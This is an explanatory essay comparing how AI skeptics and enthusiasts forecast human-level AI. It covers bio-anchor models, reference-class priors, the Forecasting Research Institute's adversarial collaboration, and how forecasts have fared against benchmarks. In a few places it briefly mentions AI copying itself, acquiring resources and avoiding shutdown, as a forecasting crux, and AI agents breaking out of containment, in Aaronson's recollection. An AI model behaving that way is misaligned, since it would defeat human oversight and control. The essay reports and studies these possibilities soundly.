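| 3.6 times a year (the forecast) | 22 | 9 |
| 10.7 times a year (the estimate for 2020 to 2025) | 12 | 5 |

While computing power grows quickly, even the huge gap between Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and that of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders changes the date of human-level AI by less than a decade. If growth slows to the rate at which chips get cheaper, the same gap changes the date by a generation. If growth stops, whether human-level AI ever arrives could depend on which estimate is right. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the brain's computing power, and studying the brain doesn't help us estimate that rate.

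### Yudkowsky's objection and the method in retrospect

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, because he thought people who don't understand how something works can't get good numbers for it by averaging guesses. He also expected researchers to discover methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as airplanes made any forecast of flight based on balloons irrelevant. If existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, he argued, somebody would probably find better ones first, so the true date was likely earlier.

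Alexander reports that in 2025 John Crox checked two forecasts against data from the research organization Epoch. They were the original forecast and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. Their big mistake was expecting better algorithms to make computing power about 30 percent more effective each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Compounded over ten years, that error amounts to a factor of about 4,000. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

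Cotra based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward more general abilities would be slower, because researchers couldn't aim at them so directly. Progress was actually faster, apparently because harder tasks leave more room for improvement. She had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about" this part of the model.

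Alexander concludes that the method was good but one wrong number spoiled the answer. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, sides with Yudkowsky, pointing out that more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which can have little bearing on how human intelligence arose. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors canceled out, leaving the most plausible one (a human brain that plans hours or days ahead) near the average. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast of modest growth averages in the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The forecast may look sensible, but including those scenarios is a reason to doubt the economist's other numbers.

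They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have appeared. Around 2024, developers began to get much better results by letting a model work longer on each question, instead of only training a bigger one. The reply counts this as the kind of shift that Cotra's model couldn't predict. Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, and a commenter on the reply agrees, because the extra time soon gets expensive. On the evidence so far, Alexander is right that progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected, but Yudkowsky was more accurate about the timing, which the forecast was meant to estimate.

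The new date of 2030 does little to confirm that the brain was the right measure, because it comes from the same model with a faster rate of growth, and nobody will know how much computation human-level AI requires until someone builds it. According to the reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of what AGI would need.

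The model was also overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for the rate of improvement in algorithms and the fall in chip prices, when it should have used a range for each. Cotra had allowed for many orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain but almost no uncertainty about the rate of progress. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the one Alexander described in 2026 as the current median.

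## How skeptics and enthusiasts set their starting probabilities

A forecaster who knows that human-level intelligence is possible, and roughly how much computing power it takes, still needs a prior before she can learn anything from recent progress in AI. People usually get one by asking how often similar things have happened in a set of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class.

Most of the difference between skeptics' and enthusiasts' priors comes from which group of past cases they compare the Singularity to. If 50 percent of new restaurants last five years, but 80 percent of those opened by experienced chefs do, an experienced chef estimating her own restaurant's chances would normally start from 80 percent, because that group is most like her. No group of past cases is much like the Singularity, so nobody can choose a prior for it this way.

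### Where skeptics start

Skeptics tend to compare the Singularity with earlier predictions that a technology was about to change everything, most of which failed or came true late. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a group of skeptics who assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that events rarely follow anyone's theory. One of them compared fears about AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

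Assuming little will change is a sensible starting point for a short deadline, but the same assumption in 1900 about the next hundred years would have been badly wrong. The list of grand promises also depends on who draws it up, since it could include electric light and air travel, which both came true.

The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, chose corporations as his reference class. Intel uses the combined intelligence of tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors. It has improved its own tools this way for decades without an intelligence explosion. An enthusiast can object that only the tools improved, since Intel's engineers didn't get faster and the company couldn't copy the best of them.

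Naam also calculated what would happen if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of how intelligent it is. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.41 times as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2). That successor could design one 1.19 times as intelligent as itself, and the gains would keep shrinking, so no later machine would be more than twice as intelligent as the first. But the calculation assumes that each generation gets only one attempt, with no extra time, money or computers, and under that assumption Intel's processors would have stopped improving long ago.

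### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad makes a more careful case for a low prior on self-improvement (B). He begins by noting that advocates typically have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years. Many advocates expect even faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

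Growth of this kind usually slows down. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the claim of explosive growth is extraordinary and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

Researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

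Enthusiasts can accept that each advance takes more research than the last and still expect an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers would be improving too. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also makes AI researchers twice as productive. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the others would fit into the next three years unless something else limited progress. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

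A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper similarly objected that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful tasks and money can buy more AI, even though the models assume that ideas get harder to find. A defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns were only one of its five reasons, and that advocates still needed a strong argument of their own.

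Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations might be that last tenth. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's 18 months but a weaker one to self-improvement in general, because ten years of progress every year could still take machines far beyond people.

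Chips also face physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chips overheat.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power produced only steady gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But whether growth looks steady or exponential depends on the scale, and nobody has a unit of intelligence that would show which scale to use. In chess, for example, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in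 the odds of winning.

Chalmers had defended the opposite view, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Alan Turing, whom he considered only slightly better at design than the average person, but whose advantage led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design anything similar.

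Together, Thorstad's reasons justify a low prior for the kind of growth Bostrom describes. They matter less for Nielsen's version of B, in which machines only have to exceed us by a wide margin fairly soon, and they don't affect A. One of Harris's readers asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. A prior that only an intelligence explosion could overcome would be of little use to anyone who wanted a warning of one.

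### Where enthusiasts start

Enthusiasts usually begin with the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, so a machine with the right program could do it. Some skeptics, such as Naam, also agree that minds can run on something other than a brain. Enthusiasts then rely on steady trends in computing power and AI performance, and on the rewards for building superintelligence, to justify a high probability that it will arrive this century.

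As the population forecast illustrates, trends are much better evidence about the next few years than about growth through several more factors of ten.

Naam argued that companies would have little to gain from building a sentient machine with a will of its own, because nobody wants a self-driving car that has its own opinions about where to go. But a company can want a machine that does an engineer's work without caring whether it is sentient, and several well-funded organizations have made human-level AI their stated goal.

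People can also agree on a reference class but disagree about what happened in it. In the discussion of Thorstad's paper, one reader said economic growth had accelerated for most of human history, which makes another acceleration seem normal. The paper's defender said the economy had moved between a few phases, each with roughly constant growth, so sustained acceleration would be new.

Even the wording of a question can change the answer. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labor until 2116. Putting the machines to work would take time, but 69 years is a very long delay. Perhaps the word "task" made the researchers think of recent progress in AI, while "labor" made them think of how slowly economies change.

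### A prior from a formula

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a prior from very little information. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth College workshop usually said to have founded the field of AI. Every year she hears how much effort went into AI research, and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability she should give to AGI arriving by a particular date.

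The simplest version of Davidson's method treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. Applied to AGI, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-year chance, f, that the forecaster chooses.

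After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(1/f + n). The chance of failing in that year is therefore

(1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f + n)

and the chance of failing in the year after that is

(1/f + n) / (1/f + n + 1)

When the forecaster multiplies these fractions for m years in a row, each top cancels the bottom of the fraction before it. What remains is the chance that every year fails. Subtracting it from 1 gives

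chance of success within m years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

When Nielsen wrote his essay in 2011, researchers had been trying for 55 years (n = 55), and he was asking about the next 100 (m = 100). For someone who starts with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability is 100/(300 − 1 + 55 + 100), or 22 percent. The table compares this with the same person's estimate in 1956 for the following century.

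| First-year chance | Chance within 100 years, as of 1956 | Chance within 100 years, as of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 in 300 | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 50 | 67 percent | 49 percent |

In this model, AI's 55 years of failure, often cited as a reason for doubt, noticeably lower an optimist's estimate but barely change a pessimist's, because the pessimist never expected success so soon. A very low estimate therefore has to come from the chance assigned to success in the first year, which comes from a reference class.

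Davidson favored a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. One of his reference classes was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. That corresponds to a first-year chance of 1 in 76, or 43 percent for the century after 2011. But a list of great achievements is likely to leave out the fields that failed. Another class was technology that transforms work and society. To illustrate his method, he supposed that such changes come less than once a century, which puts the first-year chance below 1 in 100. He called all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak.

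Nielsen's range for A, 0.1 to 0.9, goes higher than the formula allows. To reach his lower limit of 10 percent, a person needs a first-year chance of about 1 in 850, which Davidson would have accepted. To reach the 1 percent that Nielsen ruled out, a person needs a first-year chance of about 1 in 9,800, which means believing in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take nearly 10,000 years. After 55 years of failure, no first-year chance gives more than 65 percent, so an enthusiast who says 90 percent must have some other evidence.

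The formula leaves out a lot of such evidence, including how close AI has come to human abilities and how fast it is improving, which many people consider the most important facts. It also gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many did. Davidson tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent with researchers' working years and 15 percent with computing power. After combining these versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

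One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, or medicine that extends people's lives faster than they age. Anyone who accepts a probability of about 20 percent for AI should either accept a similar one for these technologies or explain why AI is different.

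A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the method as "useless" because the idea of a first trial at building AGI has no clear meaning. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, when so many steps remained. But Davidson had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their estimates were much lower at first, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the simple version's, since by then only one step might remain.

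### Two months of argument

If priors depend so heavily on the choice of reference class, people might agree more if they explained their choices to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, first in a 2022 tournament that included experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics). The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts.

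Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, so in April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people for a longer and closer discussion. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's views.

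They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A person could give this a low probability and still be enthusiastic about the Singularity. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
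| AI better than humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90 percent | 88 percent |
| World economy grows more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070 | 2 percent | 43 percent |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The forecasts changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

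The two groups gave nearly the same probability to something close to event A, near the top of Nielsen's range, but disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics expected many tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly, and businesses to take time to adopt the machines. They also expected society to react once AI began to do harm. The concerned group expected human-level machines to speed up AI research and become dangerous much sooner.

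Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it would be extraordinary for people to survive alongside something more intelligent, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Skeptics also listed everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities to get a small number, while concerned participants got a small number by doing the same for everything that had to go right for humanity to survive.

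### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. Of about 250 ideas, the one that would most narrow the gap between the two sides' forecasts was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent.

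One typical pair began 22.7 percentage points apart. If someone discovered such abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become more worried and the skeptic would hardly change their estimate. If nobody found them, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. On average, learning the answer would leave the pair about 21.5 points apart, reducing their disagreement by only about 5 percent.

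However, people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because policymakers were paying attention to AI. They were also asked about AI killing people in two separate incidents. After ten minutes of thought, the median participant said such incidents would make catastrophe more likely, but after an hour, less likely.

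Each side trusted people like itself most. Skeptics found it most informative to ask whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. Concerned participants expected to learn far more from whether certain AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median skeptic considered that question worthless as evidence.

Such stubbornness may be no worse in this debate than in others. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had new data to look at, whereas Rosenberg's participants had mainly arguments, and most of their questions won't have answers until 2030.

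### When informed people disagree

Better information doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start with the same prior, and their final probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. But as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes, the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Skeptics and enthusiasts clearly don't satisfy it, so each can update correctly and still disagree with the other.

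A skeptic or enthusiast whose prior depends on a reference class should be less sure of that choice if equally informed people chose a different one for reasons she can't refute. If she thinks Rosenberg's two groups are equally likely to be right, she should average their final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent, which gives about 10 percent. If she thinks both are wrong by a large factor in opposite directions, she might instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 1.7 percent. So even if she gives the groups equal weight, she has to decide how they are likely to be wrong before she can combine their estimates.

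She can also give them unequal weight. A skeptic who sees a 10 percent chance that the concerned group is right should still raise her estimate from 0.12 percent to about 2.1 percent, more than 17 times the original figure. An enthusiast who puts the probability of the Singularity at 99 percent, and sees a 10 percent chance that a skeptic's 1 percent is right, should come down to 89 percent. Allowing for disagreement, like allowing for flaws in an argument, matters most for people with extreme estimates. Alexander has similarly argued that when people on both sides of a question are nearly certain, many of them must be badly overconfident.

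The number of people who hold each view is a poor basis for choosing the weights. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side, so their study doesn't measure how common each view is. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become AI safety researchers, and colleagues influence each other, so 100 of them don't amount to 100 independent opinions. Superforecasters' opinions aren't independent either, because they share a method, which has worked well on questions about the next year or two. What each group has predicted before, and how often it was right, is a better guide to how far to trust it.

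## How the forecasts of both sides have fared

For most of the history of AI, enthusiasts predicted dates for human-level machines that were much too early. Since 2022, most of the large errors have been underestimates of progress, made by superforecasters, AI researchers and even many enthusiasts. The two kinds of error are hard to compare because the early predictions were about human-level AI itself, while the recent ones are mostly about test scores, revenue and mathematics.

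### Early predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were wrong by decades. In 1988 Moravec, the roboticist who argued from flight, estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, and that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers did so years early, but nobody knew how to make one think like a person.

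Good's forecast, from the same year as Simon's, also failed, but he had only said that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by the end of the century. If he meant 60 percent, his Brier score is 0.36, while a forecaster who was certain would score 1, the worst possible. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023, but he had said he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 2030, so his forecast hasn't completely failed yet.

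In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which fits Quiggin's joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Forecasters may have chosen this period because it is short enough to interest readers and long enough to excuse the lack of results so far. Experts' predictions were similar to everyone else's, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed were similar to those that had already failed.

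Armstrong and Sotala's study is good evidence that such predictions contained little information, but it couldn't show that human-level AI was far off, because if people predict "twenty years" every year, one of them will eventually be right. It also wasn't a fair comparison of enthusiasts with skeptics, because someone who expects human-level AI in a thousand years, or never, is less likely to publish a date. Most of the predictions also gave a year without a probability, so nobody could use them to check calibration.

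### Skeptics' mistakes about other technologies

Luke Muehlhauser's *Overconfident Pessimism* opens with three examples of people who were too skeptical. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. The mathematician George Polya thought nobody could ever build a machine that reasons with probabilities, but such machines became common in AI after 1988.

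Muehlhauser suspects that Wright mistook not seeing a solution for knowing that it was far away, the same mistake Yudkowsky accused Aaronson of making. Muehlhauser had noticed this among the computer scientists he talked to. They would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away.

A reader asked Muehlhauser how he could call these experts overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. He agreed that he couldn't and withdrew the accusation. Other readers pointed out that he had hand-picked his examples, as Yudkowsky had. Five years before the first moon landing, it already looked only a few years away, and people are still waiting for affordable flying cars. His list shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but not how often they are.

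He also quotes Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is steady work by many people, such as the engineers who keep making chips faster, and its results are fairly predictable. Insight is much harder to predict. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from grind, since companies have trained larger models on more data with more computing power. That progress should have been relatively easy to predict, but many forecasters still got it badly wrong.

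### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The next table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

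| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
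| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but they didn't underestimate new technology in general. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the climate experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

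Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend will continue. The medians of many forecasts were much more accurate, but even they did not outperform trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, had mentioned a similar result from politics, where experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It argued that AI might be easier to predict because progress in many kinds of research had been "impressively regular". Progress has often been regular, but forecasters haven't always expected the trend to continue.

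The superforecasters have since changed their views. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median superforecaster also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 instead of 2050, assuming that it arrives this century, which both groups thought 80 percent likely. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost.

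### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have also moved their dates a long way. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A year earlier, the first date had been 2060, according to Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the second had been 2164, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Nobody knows yet whether the new dates are right, but a forecast that moved this far in about a year was either poorly considered or based on very weak evidence.

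In a later survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its AI agents had found the proof, and a computer had checked it. Mathematicians have clashed over who deserves the credit, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*.

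But a median year can hide wide disagreement. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 survey and found that the middle half of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task typically chose one 20 years away. Those asked for probabilities at fixed dates typically didn't reach 50 percent until 40 years away. If changing the form of a question can double the predicted wait, part of a 28-year error may come from the wording.

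Other experts were less far off. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. This question is easier because help counts, but 2040 is much closer to the right answer than 2054.

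Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours whom most people would consider an AI enthusiast, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Yet he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. Todd says the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a forecast made in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

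Many skeptics never gave a number, so their forecasts are hard to score. Scott Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take many centuries or millennia, but has since revised his view. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues used to say the time to panic would be when AI agents were breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI was solving Millennium problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true", and criticizes people who deny that AI could do something and then, once it does, claim that nobody ever denied it. His original guess was about human-level AI, so it hasn't strictly failed, but he no longer defends the outlook behind it.

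### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Some recent forecasts proved too low within weeks. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's experts predicted AI's best score on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes.

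A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. That is not a small gain over either one or three, but on a test this small, a difference of two or three problems can make a forecast wrong by years.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of an Anthropic model.

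Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Part of the later rise may reflect changes to the test. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But AI had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 six months before the corrections.

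Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. He also treated a rise in test scores from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12 percent, although on a steady trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Other people got the same test almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group was firmly on the enthusiasts' side.

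| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 72 percent | 88 percent | 81 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 73 percent |
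| FrontierMath | 24 percent | 40 percent | 41 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called technology the country's most important problem | 0.4 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

The forecasters were close on three of the five tests, too low on Cybench and somewhat too low on OSWorld. They did worse on events outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

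The same survey shows that these scores are weak evidence about the main dispute. People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can predict test scores well and still think that the tests have little to do with human-level AI.

Skeptics have been right about the wider economy so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and it hasn't had one. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may be too high.

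### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several coauthors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They included many figures that people could check later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

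The scenario overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. It put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the real figure was about $20 billion. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October, four months later than in the scenario. The scenario's general description of AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable was fairly accurate.

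The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 percent by averaging over categories of prediction, 75 percent by averaging over individual predictions, and 84 percent by taking the median. The length of tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on a graph they had published with the scenario. But the graph contained an error, and the pace was 104 percent of that on a corrected curve. They disclosed all of this, but people who grade their own forecasts have many such choices, and it would be better if someone else made them.

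They raised the grade to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent, meaning events were taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario. This is a small error for a forecast that many people had considered absurdly fast. The scenario was also meant to show the single most likely course of events. Its writers thought AI would more likely than not progress more slowly, because events can run late by much more than they can run early.

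The leaders of AI companies have also mostly been too optimistic. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than these leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. But Todd thinks the leaders were closer to the truth than the panel over the 18 months to October 2026. He estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

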